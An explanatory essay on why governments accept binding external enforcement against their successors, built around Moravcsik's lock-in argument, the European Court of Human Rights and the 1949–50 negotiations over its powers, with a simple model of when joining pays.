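# Why governments accept binding external enforcement against their successors, and whether the motive extends to an AI enforcer

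## What it means for a government to accept an external enforcer

An external enforcer is a body outside a state's control that decides whether the state has broken a commitment and imposes consequences if it has. Examples include trade tribunals and regional human rights courts. The most developed human rights court is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The Council is separate from the European Union, though every EU member belongs to it. Political scientists have long disagreed about why governments submit to such a court. One answer, the lock-in argument, is that they want to constrain the domestic rivals who may govern after them. If that is right, the same motive might lead some domestic groups to want a stricter enforcer than any court, such as an AI system that no government could override,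 though no such system exists.

Most treaties give a government a visible benefit in return for its commitments. A government that cuts its tariffs gets lower tariffs abroad, and if it cheats, its partners can raise theirs again. A human rights treaty involves no such exchange. It covers what a state does in its own prisons, courts and barracks, and if that state beats its prisoners, its neighbours gain nothing by beating theirs in return. In *Britain and the Creation of the United Nations Human Rights Regime*, the political scientists Moravcsik and Evrigenis (2003) argue that governments' acceptance of these treaties is puzzling because there is no threat of reciprocal action. They also count only 13 complaints brought by states in nearly half a century of the Strasbourg system, compared with 117,169 brought by individuals and groups.

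A government that joins the European Convention on Human Rights is mostly giving its own residents a way to bring cases against it. Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* asks why any government, democratic or dictatorial, would favour an effective independent authority whose sole purpose is to limit its power at home. The question is awkward for democracies too, because the judges in Strasbourg can rule that a law violates the Convention even if an elected parliament passed it properly.

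### From complaint to judgment

The treaty behind the Court is the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually called the European Convention on Human Rights. Before a prisoner can complain to the Court in Strasbourg that the conditions in his cell amount to degrading treatment, which Article 3 forbids, he must take his complaint as far as his own country's courts will hear it. This requirement to exhaust domestic remedies gives the state a chance to put the matter right itself. He then has four months from the last domestic decision to apply. He must give his name and claim to be a victim himself, and the Court will not take up a matter it has already examined unless he brings new facts.

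The European Court of Human Rights declares most applications inadmissible. A single judge, who cannot be the one elected for the accused state, can reject a plainly hopeless case, and nobody can appeal against the rejection. A committee of three judges handles questions that earlier rulings have already settled. Harder cases go to a Chamber of seven, and a few reach a Grand Chamber of seventeen. The Court's *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026) reports that the Court disposed of 38,573 applications that year and declared 28,589 of them inadmissible. Only 7,011 ended in a judgment, and because the Court joins similar complaints, those came to 914 judgments. The judges found at least one violation in 816 of the 914, or about nine in ten, according to the Council of Europe's notice *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*. That share is high partly because the Court has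 already rejected many weak complaints by then.

Governments have some say in choosing the judges but very little influence over them afterward. Each state nominates three candidates for its seat, and the Council's Parliamentary Assembly picks one. Judges serve nine years and cannot stand again, so they have no reason to court support for a second term. Only a two-thirds majority of the other judges can dismiss a judge.

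If the prisoner wins, the Court can award him compensation, and under Article 46 the state has undertaken to abide by the judgment. The case then goes to the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their representatives in Strasbourg. The government submits a plan and largely chooses how to comply. It usually has to do something for the prisoner himself (an "individual measure", such as reopening an unfair trial), and it may also have to prevent the same thing from happening to others (a "general measure", such as a new statute or a refurbished prison). The Committee closes the case once it is satisfied.

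If a government refuses to comply, the Committee can keep the case on its agenda and pass resolutions. After formal notice, and by a two-thirds vote, it can ask the Court whether the state has failed in its duty to obey. If the Court finds that the state has failed, it sends the case back to the Committee to consider what measures to take. The Convention sets out no further step, and it provides no police force, bailiffs or power to seize a state's assets.

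### Two clauses that used to be optional

Two features make this system a serious constraint. The first is compulsory jurisdiction, a court's power to hear cases against a state without that state's consent to each case. The second is individual petition, a private person's right to bring a case against a state before an international body. Each is of limited use without the other. A government that could decline jurisdiction would decline the cases that embarrassed it, and a court open only to governments would have had 13 complaints to consider in half a century.

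In 1950 the European Convention on Human Rights made both individual petition and the Court's jurisdiction optional. A state could ratify the Convention and still leave its own residents with no way to reach the Court. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 11* (1994) describes considerable opposition to having a court at all, from those who saw no real need for one among member states. It describes the optional clauses as a compromise with the states that thought a court essential. The compromise divided the work among three bodies. A Commission screened the petitions, established the facts and gave an opinion. The Court ruled on a case only if the Commission or a state concerned referred it, since the drafters did not think it appropriate for the applicant to do so. The Committee of Ministers decided all other cases, so politicians were judging other politicians' conduct.

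Every member state eventually accepted both clauses, as Moravcsik notes. Protocol 11, an amending treaty in force since 1 November 1998, then made them a condition of membership, abolished the Commission and set up the single permanent Court that exists today. It would be a mistake to read this reform as a fresh decision by some forty governments to bind their successors, because the reasons on record were mostly about workload. The Commission registered 404 applications in 1981 and 2,037 in 1993, and a case took more than five years on average to reach a final decision.

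Before 1998, optional clauses let a state belong to the European Convention on Human Rights without accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Since then, a government that wants to be rid of the Court has had to leave the whole treaty, which is much more conspicuous. Later reformers treated judicial supervision and the right of individual application as settled. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* to Protocol 14, which came into force in 2010, lists both among the features that reform should in no way affect.

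### Deciding, executing and preventing exit

An enforcer may hold any of three powers: the power to decide whether a state has broken its commitment, the power to execute that decision against the state's will, and the power to prevent the state from leaving the arrangement. An institution can be strong in one and very weak in another.

The Strasbourg court has strong power to decide. Its jurisdiction covers every question about what the Convention means and how it applies, and if a state disputes that jurisdiction, the Court decides. Under Convention law, no national court or parliament can reverse a final judgment.

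The European Court of Human Rights has little power to enforce its judgments, but governments have often complied with them. In 2000, Moravcsik pointed to hundreds of cases in which governments had amended laws, reopened proceedings or paid damages. When the Court ruled against the exclusion of gay people from the British armed forces, the British government immediately announced that it would comply. Legal scholars of that period considered the Court's judgments as effective as those of any domestic court.

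That verdict looks too generous for the present membership. The Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions of the European Court* (2026) reports that the Committee of Ministers closed 949 cases in 2025 and that 3,889 remained open against member states at the end of the year. Among the open "leading" cases, which expose a problem that often calls for a change in law or practice, 526, or about 45 per cent, had been open for more than five years. Some cases stay open because the remedy is slow, since rebuilding a prison system takes years even with goodwill, but some states are plainly not trying. Azerbaijan stopped engaging with the Committee after March 2025. Türkiye kept Osman Kavala, a businessman and philanthropist, in prison although the Committee took up his case at every meeting that year and held that only his release would end the breach. Six states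 account for roughly 65 per cent of the open cases. The Court has the same formal powers over every member state but gets very different results, which suggests that its judgments are enforced mostly from inside the state, by judges, civil servants and politicians who have something to lose from defiance.

The enforcer has almost no power to prevent a state from leaving. Under Article 58 of the Council of Europe's treaty, a state may leave on six months' notice once it has been a member for five years, and every current member passed that mark long ago. Under the treaty, a political party that won an election on a promise to leave could therefore take the state out within its first year in office, although the state's own constitution may put further obstacles in the way. The treaty also lets a government temporarily suspend some of its obligations in a war or another emergency that threatens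 the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and never the ban on torture.

Under the exit clause, a state that leaves still answers for what it did before its departure took effect, and so does a state that loses its membership. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, and the Court is still processing the outstanding applications against it (The Irish Times, 2026). There were about 7,200 of these at the end of 2025, according to the European Court of Human Rights. Russia has stopped communicating with the Committee of Ministers about judgments, and the Council puts its unpaid compensation, with interest, at more than three billion euros. The Court can still decide these cases, but no body can collect the money. Expulsion is an odd sanction because it frees the state from the Court's scrutiny of anything it does afterwards.

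### What a government gives up, and what it cannot know

Governments worry about accepting an external enforcer, even one that cannot compel obedience or stop them from leaving, because they lose some freedom of action. Political scientists call this loss sovereignty cost. A sports club faces a small version of it when it joins a national federation whose tribunal can overturn the decisions of club committees. The committee can no longer expel a troublesome member simply by a show of hands, even if nearly everyone in the club wants him to go.

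A state that accepts an external enforcer can face complaints from an unexpected source. In 1956 Greece lodged a complaint about British policy in Cyprus, then a British colony, and Moravcsik and Evrigenis quote British officials' exasperation at being "committed to this wretched Covenant" with no way out. Britain could not yet leave, because the Convention had come into force only in September 1953 and its five-year bar on leaving still had about two years to run. Some governments still object to the constraints. Agence Europe's *European Court of Human Rights celebrates a “very productive” 2025*, a news report from January 2026, noted that several EU states were challenging the Court's case law on migration.

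Moravcsik argues that a government is likely to give up more by accepting an international judge than a domestic one. A list of rights written for many countries will match none of their legal traditions exactly, and a single court has to override local peculiarities to keep its body of law coherent. Britain had to change more than most because it had neither a written bill of rights nor a constitutional court. On this account, some resistance to the Strasbourg court is a defence of national democratic practice rather than a sign that a government wants to mistreat people.

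The other quantity in the calculation is political uncertainty, which is a government's doubt about who will hold power later and what they will do with it. The sports club's committee, for example, faces an election next spring and does not know who will win, or whether the winners will keep the youth team or sell the pitch. Every government that can lose office has some doubt of this kind, but the stakes range from a different rate of income tax in one country to the end of elections in another.

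The two standard explanations for human rights courts give this doubt little role. The first, which international relations scholars call realist, is that powerful states coerce or bribe weaker ones into accepting the commitment. The second, called ideational, is that campaigners and established democracies persuade governments to accept it because respecting human rights is the right way for a state to behave. In both explanations the cause comes from abroad, whereas in the lock-in argument it is domestic, a government's fear of whoever governs next.

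## The lock-in argument, premise by premise

Moravcsik thinks a government accepts a human rights court when it values the reduction in political uncertainty more than the sovereignty it gives up. A sports club's committee that expects to lose next spring's election might join a national federation for much the same reason. If it takes the club in while it still holds office, its rivals will also have to answer to the federation's tribunal if they win.

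Moravcsik does not set the argument out as a list, but it comes to four premises:

1. The government may lose power.
2. A likely successor would do serious harm, at least in the government's eyes.
3. An outside body can reduce that harm.
4. The reduction is worth more to the government than the freedom of action it gives up.

The argument needs all four premises. A government that is nearly sure to lose the next election has no use for an outside court if the opposition only wants a different rate of income tax. Even if it dreads its successor, the court is no help if the successor would ignore it.

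The premise that an outside body can reduce the harm looks the shakiest, given how little the Strasbourg court can do to a state that defies it. Moravcsik answers that a ruling from abroad alerts people at home that their government has crossed a line, and they then resist, so the court does not have to stop the successor by itself. If so, the court's usefulness depends on whether judges, voters and opposition parties can still act when the ruling arrives. Moravcsik also notes that amending a national constitution usually takes a supermajority, while parliaments generally ratify treaties by a simple majority. The limit on a treaty's nondemocratic opponents is therefore their coercive power.

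### Where the idea comes from

The lock-in argument began in domestic politics. Politicians often set up courts, regulatory agencies and central banks that they do not fully control. In 1990 the political scientist Terry Moe argued that politicians who hold power today know that, in a line Moravcsik quotes, "other political actors with different and perhaps opposing interests may gain that right tomorrow". So they use their temporary hold on office to design institutions that will keep serving their aims after they have gone, often leaving the losers much worse off. *Power and Political Institutions* (Moe 2005) still objects that rational choice theory, which explains politics by individuals' calculated self-interest, tends to treat institutions as voluntary cooperation that benefits everyone.

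A politician who thinks as Moe describes has to give up some control himself, because an agency that obeyed all his orders would also obey his successor's. Giving up control can backfire. Moravcsik cites the legal scholars Landes and Posner on the sixty years before the New Deal, when American federal judges obstructed reforms that Congress favoured.

Moravcsik extends the argument to international courts. He has in mind successors that are openly nondemocratic, or elected ones that subvert democracy from within, as happened in Italy and Germany between the wars. Such a government might well take over the national courts, but it would find the judges in Strasbourg much harder to replace. This seems to be the main reason a government that fears such a successor would turn to an international court instead of setting up another one at home.

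### Who joins and who refuses

Moravcsik's argument implies that the countries with the longest record of respecting rights have little reason to accept binding enforcement of them. The government of an old democracy has little to fear from its successors, so a court would do little to make the country's future safer but could still strike down its laws. He also conjectures that this drawback grows as a democracy ages, because people become attached to their country's distinctive institutions and those institutions drift further from the international norm.

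An established democracy may still want such a court for its neighbours, because it expects them to be more peaceful if they are democracies. Moravcsik therefore expects it to support declarations and optional clauses, which can bind newer democracies without binding established ones.

Dictatorships refuse binding external enforcement because they have no democracy to protect and would face constant challenges to the way they rule. Moravcsik expects almost as much reluctance from governments still using extralegal means to complete a transition to democracy. The likely supporters are therefore a fairly narrow group of governments that are firmly committed to democracy but face strong challengers at home. His examples of such challengers are military officers, communists, fascists and religious fundamentalists.

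Nothing in the reasoning requires the government to be better than the rivals it fears. Moravcsik gives three general conditions under which governments should make commitments of this kind, and none of them mentions rights or democracy:

- The government fears future political uncertainty at home.
- A consensus of foreign governments supports its position.
- International cooperation helps to induce people at home to support keeping the current policy.

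The foreign consensus matters because foreign governments help run the enforcer. If they sympathised with the rivals, the government would be locking in the wrong policy.

On Moravcsik's reading, Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement meets all three conditions. Mexico won relatively few economic concessions from the United States and Canada, and many analysts concluded that its government mainly wanted to protect its free-market reforms from later backsliding. The Mexican government's views were closer to those of the US and Canadian governments than to those of Mexican protectionists, and breaking the agreement unilaterally looked expensive.

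Autocrats can use the same device. The Holy Alliance, a nineteenth-century league of monarchies, tried to block liberalism and nationalism within its members' borders as well as abroad. Communist governments in Eastern Europe later supported Warsaw Pact membership partly because they feared for their legitimacy at home.

### An entry threshold

Simple arithmetic can show the trade-off. The symbols and numbers are illustrative and do not come from Moravcsik. Let q be the probability of a hostile successor, meaning one whose unconstrained rule the present government fears. Let L be the loss the government expects under that rule, e the share of L that the enforcer prevents, and c the loss from reduced sovereignty if no hostile successor comes.

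With probability q the hostile successor arrives, and having joined saves the government e·L. With probability 1 − q nobody of the kind arrives, and the government has paid c for protection it did not need. Joining pays when

q·e·L > (1 − q)·c

Collecting the terms in q gives q·(c + e·L) > c, so joining pays when q is higher than

c / (c + e·L)

This is the entry threshold. With L = 100, e = 0.3 and c = 4, it is 4/34, or about 12 per cent. A new democracy that puts the danger at 20 per cent can expect to save 6 and lose 3.2, so it joins. An old democracy that puts it at 1 per cent can expect to save 0.3 and lose almost 4, so it stays out. Both consider the same court and fear the same harm, but they differ in how likely they think that harm is.

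The probability q is not the chance of losing the next election. A government might be 60 per cent likely to lose to an ordinary opposition and only 1 per cent likely to lose to anyone it really fears. The other quantities matter a great deal too:

| Case | L | e | c | Entry threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 100 | 0.3 | 4 | 12% |
| Weaker enforcer | 100 | 0.1 | 4 | 29% |
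| More intrusive enforcer | 100 | 0.3 | 10 | 25% |
| Less dangerous rival | 20 | 0.3 | 4 | 40% |

In each of the last three cases the new democracy at 20 per cent stays out. A new democracy's fear of its rivals is therefore not enough to predict that it will join. The democracy also has to believe that the court would do some good and would not interfere too much in the meantime.

For a dictatorship, c is high, but e is a bigger obstacle. If the rivals it fears are democrats, it would need an enforcer more like the Holy Alliance, because a human rights court will do almost nothing to restrain them. With such a court, e is close to zero, so the threshold is close to 100 per cent however much the dictatorship fears its rivals.

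The formula doesn't count a hostile successor's lost freedom as a loss, because the present government wants that successor constrained. It also treats several unmeasurable quantities as known. A government that wants to join for some other reason can easily convince itself that q is high, so its speeches about the danger are weak evidence of why it joined.

### Binding oneself and binding others

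Political theorists have often explained constitutions with the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without following them to his death. On this view, a people binds itself in a calm moment because it knows it will be tempted later. The chapter on constitutions in philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* traces the comparison back to Spinoza, who pointed out that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but did not let them repeal established laws.

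Elster built on the Ulysses story in 1979 but later corrected his argument. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the same book, Elster (2000) credits the correction to a critical remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics only try to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster thinks the remark is too stark, but closer to the truth about constitutions than his earlier view. He adds that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

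The lock-in argument is mostly about binding others, although Moravcsik uses the term "self-binding". The term fits the state, which is legally the same party before and after an election, but it fits the politicians badly. Politicians who expect to govern under a constraint bear its drawbacks as well as its benefits, so they have a reason not to make it too strict. They have less reason to be careful if they expect it to bind their rivals instead.

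Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The question is harder in politics, because the leader who wants to be released from a commitment is not the one who made it, and may have won an election by promising to end it.

A government usually cannot bind its successors without binding itself, because a treaty also applies to the government that signs it. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, notes that treaties can meet an incumbent's wish to constrain its successors if they commit future policymakers, "but not necessarily present" ones. A long delay between signature and entry into force would come close to this, lowering c in the formula above without changing L.

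### Signalling to outsiders

A government may also join a regime to show outsiders what kind of government it is. This is signalling, and it differs from lock-in because the benefit comes from how outsiders respond rather than from binding successors. The sports club's committee might join the federation to reassure a sponsor, without considering next spring's election. The sponsor is impressed because a committee with something to hide would not have wanted a tribunal scrutinising its conduct.

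The two motives should lead governments to care about different features of a commitment. A government that wants to signal needs its audience to notice the commitment, but would not much mind if the commitment lapsed when it left office. A government that wants to constrain its successors needs the commitment to last, and would want it even if no one abroad knew about it.

The motives are hard to separate in practice. An investor considering a factory in Mexico in the 1990s would have cared about the next government's policies as well as the current one's, so a treaty that bound the next government would also have been a good signal to investors. Moravcsik's phrase, that governments tie hands to make current policies credible, covers both motives. Evidence that a government gained credibility abroad therefore does not show that it was worried about its rivals at home.

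### What settling an issue costs at the polls

Betz (2018), in *The electoral costs of policy commitments*, raises an objection that the four premises don't address. Parties win elections partly by differing from their opponents. Once a government locks in a policy, it can no longer campaign on the threat that the opposition will reverse it. Betz concludes that parties seeking office have a reason not to bind their successors, and he develops the argument using independent central banks. A party that voters trust on inflation, for instance, loses much of that advantage once an independent bank controls interest rates whoever wins.

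The same difficulty could arise with a court. A party that presents itself as the only barrier against extremists weakens its appeal to voters if it builds a second barrier. Suppose the lost votes are worth k to the government, whatever happens afterwards. The threshold rises to (c + k)/(c + e·L). With k = 3 and the starting numbers, it rises from 12 to about 21 per cent, so the new democracy at 20 per cent just stays out. With the less dangerous rival, it rises from 40 to 70 per cent. Betz's objection is therefore strongest where the parties disagree about ordinary policy. Where the government fears prison or the end of elections, L may be so large that a few lost votes hardly matter.

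In a study of post-Soviet countries, Baerg and colleagues (2020) found that the nominating politician's re-election strategy was an important predictor of central bank independence. This suggests that politicians think about their own next election when they decide how much power to give away, though it does not confirm Betz's mechanism.

Harstad describes an incumbent who prefers a weak treaty because she wants future compliance to depend on her re-election. Voters who care about the treaty then have a reason to keep her. This is nearly the reverse of lock-in, since she gains from leaving her successor free to break the commitment.

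By contrast, Blake (2013) argues in *Thinking Ahead*, a study of investment treaties, that governments with short time horizons accept stricter commitments because they expect to leave office before the constraints start to hurt. In the formula, this means a lower c. If c falls from 4 to 2, the threshold drops from 12 to about 6 per cent.

But a government that cared about nothing after its departure would also have an L of zero, and it would gain nothing by constraining anyone. A short time horizon favours lock-in only if the politicians still care what their successors do, perhaps because they will have to live in the country and could be imprisoned there. Otherwise Blake's pattern may just reflect indifference, with governments giving away powers they do not expect to use.

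### Binding successors through debt

Governments can also constrain their successors without a court or treaty by leaving them debts, as economists worked out in the 1980s. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, working paper 1987, final version 1990) opens with a newspaper's remark that President Reagan secretly loved his deficit because it discouraged new spending on social welfare.

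In their model two parties alternate in office and disagree only about what public money should buy. One wants only defence, say, and the other only welfare. Neither can dictate the other's future taxes or spending, but each can borrow, and the model assumes that every later government repays. In the two-period version, the party in office starts with no debt and chooses how much debt, b, to leave behind. It picks the b that maximises

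In(0, b) + δ·[P·In(b, 0) + (1 − P)·Out(b, 0)]

Here *In* is the party's wellbeing in a term when it governs, and *Out* is its wellbeing in a term when its rival governs. The two entries in each bracket are the debt at the start and end of the term. P is the party's chance of re-election, and δ is how much it values the next term compared with this one.

Inherited debt hurts the party if it governs, because it has to raise taxes and cut spending it values. If the rival governs, the cuts fall on spending the party never wanted, and Alesina and Tabellini show that the party out of office gains from the debt. Leaving debt therefore becomes more attractive as P falls. A ruler certain to stay in office would run no debt in the long run, but alternating parties borrow more when their preferences are further apart and when the incumbent is more likely to lose.

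Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, look instead at disagreement over total spending. A conservative government that expects a high-spending successor can cut taxes now and leave it more debt, so that repayments crowd out the successor's programmes. But this spreads taxes less efficiently over time. Only a "stubborn" government, meaning roughly one that cares more about low spending than about spreading taxes efficiently, borrows more than it would if it were staying in power. Public spending ends up between the levels the two governments would have chosen if each had ruled throughout. A left-wing government has the opposite incentive and pays down debt to encourage its successor to spend more.

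Pettersson Lidbom (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested the two models against each other on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections. He could not observe how likely each government thought it was to lose, so he used actual election results, corrected using how often each municipality tended to change hands. Right-wing governments certain of losing left about 15 per cent more debt than they would have if certain of staying, and left-wing ones left about 11 per cent less. This fits Persson and Svensson's model but not Alesina and Tabellini's, in which both sides borrow more when they expect to lose.

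The Swedish result is good evidence that politicians act on the expectation of defeat, even when the successor is only the other mainstream bloc. But it is fairly isolated, since the four earlier studies Pettersson Lidbom knew of had found no systematic sign of strategic borrowing. He attributes their null results to the small number of national elections in the American data and the differences between countries in the international data.

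Debt supports the lock-in argument's claim that governments try to constrain their successors, but it also shows that they can do so without accepting an external enforcer. Debt probably works because a successor who refuses to repay will find it hard to borrow again. A successor who mistreats prisoners faces no similar penalty. Debt can limit a successor's budget, but it also cannot stop him from closing newspapers, because that costs very little.

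### The same motive in a treaty

Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, apply the reasoning behind the debt models to environmental treaties. Each government in their model would like future governments to cut pollution, but would rather spend the money on other things while it is in office itself. It therefore wants to constrain its own party's later governments as well as its rivals', which blurs the line between binding oneself and binding others. The gap between what a government wants later governments to do and what they will actually do depends on

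β = 1 − (1 − p)·Δ/b

where p is the party's chance of holding power in future, Δ is the extra value it places on money that it gets to spend itself, and b measures how much the country gains from polluting at its preferred level. When β is 1, there is no gap. Frequent changes of government and sharper divisions between the parties both push β down.

The standard economic model predicts that at most three countries will join an ambitious and binding treaty, because each member has to cut pollution for the sake of the others while countries outside benefit for free. Harstad and Kessler find that the largest stable membership is instead

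2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²)

where ε is the pollution that each unit of emissions causes in every other country and γ is the pollution it causes at home. If β is 1, this gives three. If β is 0.8 and ε is a fifth of γ, it gives five countries, and if ε is a tenth of γ, it gives eight. The desire to constrain later governments brings in members that would otherwise have stayed out, and it does so most when the pollution stays mainly at home. A human rights treaty, with almost no effects across borders, is an extreme case.

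These membership figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that governments cannot bind their successors by domestic means, since otherwise they would not need the treaty for that purpose. The second is that every member complies. When Harstad and Kessler drop the second assumption and only the threat of retaliation enforces the treaty, a moderate gap can still help, because a government expects to do worse outside the treaty. Too large a gap leads governments to defect, because they care too little about retaliation that comes later. Frequent changes of power can therefore give a government a reason to sign a treaty that its successors will have a reason to break.

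## The founding of the European Convention as a test

In 1949 and 1950 the governments of Western Europe had to decide how strict a human rights court they wanted. Moravcsik uses their positions to test the lock-in argument against the realist and ideational explanations. If powerful states impose such courts on weaker ones, or long-established democracies persuade the rest, Britain and the Scandinavian countries should have led the campaign for a strict court. If the lock-in argument is right, the pressure should have come from countries such as Italy, where democracy was only a few years old and might not last.

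Moravcsik counts a government as a supporter if it wanted both compulsory jurisdiction and individual petition to bind every member, and as an opponent if it wanted either to be optional or left out. He then sorts the countries by the age of their democracies. "Established" democracies had been continuously democratic since before 1920, and "new" ones since some point between 1920 and 1950. Foreign occupation does not count as a break but domestic dictatorship does, so the Netherlands is established, while France is new because of the wartime Vichy regime. Greece and Turkey form a third group, because the army still limited democracy in both and Greece had just come out of a civil war.

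All six new democracies (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) supported mandatory enforcement. Six of the seven established democracies did not. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom opposed it, and Luxembourg opposed some measures and abstained on others. Belgium, the seventh, initially opposed it but changed sides late in the negotiations. Greece and Turkey also opposed it. Support was therefore high in the middle of the scale and low at both ends, as the lock-in argument predicts.

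Moravcsik also checks some simpler explanations, and none fits. Colonial powers were on both sides, with France and Belgium in favour and Britain and the Netherlands against. The countries that Germany had invaded were also split, with the Danes, Dutch and Norwegians disagreeing with the French and Belgians. France and Ireland were in favour, though their traditions of parliamentary supremacy were as strong as those in some of the countries that refused. He finds no sign in the published record that any government threatened or bribed another into a stronger commitment.

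### What delegates and officials said

The Convention's main French advocate was Pierre-Henri Teitgen, a former minister and resistance organiser. He told the Council of Europe's Consultative Assembly that the threats to democracy were fascism, Hitlerism and communism. He asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the case of Giacomo Matteotti, a socialist deputy whom Fascists murdered in 1924. The danger from communism was also close at hand, because the French Communist Party was then winning more votes than any other party in the country.

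Italian and German delegates were among the most persistent in making this case. Benvenuti, an Italian delegate, proposed perhaps the most ambitious plan for central institutions and argued that totalitarian movements were especially dangerous where democracy was not yet firmly established. A German delegate suggested that member states should come to each other's aid, apparently by force, if freedom were threatened in any of them. Most delegates expected much less and thought, as Moravcsik does, that a ruling from abroad would rouse opposition at home.

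These speeches fit the lock-in argument well, but the speakers were members of an assembly and did not necessarily speak for their governments. Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, who called the plan "a system of collective security against tyranny and oppression", was a British Conservative in opposition to a Labour government that wanted no such court. Teitgen was also thinking about Germany. He recalled that Konrad Adenauer, soon to be West Germany's first chancellor, had told him in 1949 that integration was needed to restrain Germany. Adenauer was asking for outside constraints on his own country, but for Teitgen a hostile German government would have been a foreign one.

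The only confidential government papers in Moravcsik's study are British. They show that ministers and officials were willing to declare rights but not to let a court enforce them. W. E. Beckett, legal adviser to the Foreign Office, wrote that the British were "dead against" an international court open to aggrieved individuals. Yet the Foreign Office told the Cabinet in 1950 that British law already matched the Convention in all but a few fairly trivial cases.

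The harms ministers foresaw were mostly small. The Lord Chancellor, William Jowitt, worried that judges could no longer imprison litigants who threw eggs at them, and a ministerial brief warned of cases from "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type". Jowitt also gave a more serious example, detention without trial in an emergency. Moravcsik finds no suggestion in these discussions that the Convention might protect Britain from a future British government. In terms of the entry threshold, ministers thought c was modest but q was almost zero.

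Ministers did worry that a later government might have to give way to public pressure and accept the Court, so they asked for the six-month exit clause. This is close to the opposite of lock-in, because they wanted later governments to be free to leave.

### How Britain weakened the draft

Britain got most of what it wanted, as Simpson (2001) shows in *Britain and the European Convention*. The Foreign Office disliked the loose definitions and the court in the Assembly's draft, and supported sending the draft to a committee of legal experts. When the experts could not agree, Britain proposed a conference of senior officials who would act on instructions from their governments. Other governments knew there would be no Convention unless Britain accepted the terms.

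At that conference, in June 1950, Sweden proposed the compromise that made the Court's jurisdiction optional. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, had told his negotiators to veto mandatory individual petition even if Britain stood alone. In August the other ministers agreed to make individual petition optional as well. Only Ireland abstained, because it objected to the weakening of the text.

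Britain had never much wanted the treaty, but Foreign Office officials thought that refusing to sign would be almost indefensible when nearly every other member of the Council of Europe accepted the text. They also wanted a statement of Western principles to set against communism. Simpson adds that the Council might have collapsed if it had failed to produce a convention, and that Britain would have taken the blame. The Cabinet treated the Convention as a matter of foreign policy and expected it to have little effect at home.

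The British papers are good evidence that Britain, an old democracy, saw no domestic benefit in a court, but they cannot show what the French or Italian cabinets wanted. Moravcsik relies on negotiating positions and public speeches for the countries where the lock-in motive should have been strongest.

### Austria and the small sample

Moravcsik's coding of Austria as a supporter looks doubtful, so it is safer to leave Austria out. Austria was under foreign occupation in 1950, joined the Council of Europe only in 1956, and is not on Simpson's list of states that took part in the negotiations. Moravcsik explains that West Germany participated actively despite having no vote, but he gives no explanation for Austria.

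The sample is small even with Austria, so chance might have produced the pattern. The table gives the probability that, if the supporters had been chosen at random, every new democracy would have been among them. The calculation is not Moravcsik's.

| Countries counted | New democracies | Supporters | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 | 6 | 7 | 0.1% |
| Without Austria | 5 | 6 | 0.3% |
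| Without Austria and West Germany | 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| The same 13, with France as established | 3 | 5 | 3.5% |
| The same 13, with France and Ireland as established | 2 | 5 | 13% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because governments influence one another and these are not a random sample. They suggest that losing Austria hardly matters. Moravcsik says that recategorising a borderline country such as France would not undermine the relationship, and the table mostly supports this. France's classification is open to dispute because it had been a democracy for about seventy years before its defeat in 1940.

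Moving Ireland as well weakens Moravcsik's case more. Ireland had held competitive elections since 1922, and in 1950 no communist or fascist party there was close to power. Moravcsik uses a democracy's age as a proxy for how much its government feared losing it. Ireland is an odd member of the group if judged by that fear, though it held out longest for a strong Convention.

A more serious problem is that Moravcsik combines the question of whether to create a court with that of whether to allow individual petition (complaints by private people), and governments divided differently on the two. When the experts discussed a court early in 1950, only those from France, Italy, Belgium and Ireland wanted one, according to Simpson. But at the officials' conference in June, only Britain and Greece opposed individual petition. Moravcsik's table lists Denmark, Norway and Sweden as opponents because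 they wanted the Court to be optional, yet they did not join Britain in opposing individual petition.

Moravcsik acknowledges that governments' positions on individual petition are harder to determine, because they could already see that it would be optional. He thinks the Netherlands may have been sceptical too. Even so, his pattern is strong for the Court and weak for individual petition.

### When governments accepted the obligations

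A government could call for a mandatory court in 1950 without later submitting to one. Hansard (1985), the official record of the British Parliament, lists the dates on which states accepted individual petition. The table shows those years alongside the years of ratification, mostly from Simpson, and the positions Moravcsik reports.

| Country | Mandatory enforcement in 1949–50 | Ratified | Accepted individual petition |
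| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | for | 1953 | 1953 |
| West Germany | for | 1952 | 1955 |
| Iceland | for | 1953 | 1955 |
| Belgium | for, late | 1955 | 1955 |
| Austria | for (doubtful) | 1958 | 1958 |
| Italy | for | 1955 | 1973 |
| France | for | 1974 | 1981 |
| Sweden | against | 1952 | 1952 |
| Denmark | against | 1953 | 1953 |
| Norway | against | 1952 | 1955 |
| Luxembourg | against or abstaining | 1953 | 1958 |
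| Netherlands | against | 1954 | 1960 |
| United Kingdom | against | 1951 | 1966 |
| Greece | against | 1953 | not by mid-November 1985 |
| Turkey | against | 1954 | not by mid-November 1985 |

A government's position in 1950 was a poor guide to how soon its country would let residents complain. Sweden, which had opposed mandatory enforcement, was the first to do so, and Denmark was the second. Italy and France, which had supported it, followed more than twenty and nearly thirty years after Sweden. The median date of acceptance was 1955 among the seven supporters and between 1955 and 1958 among the six established democracies that had been opposed.

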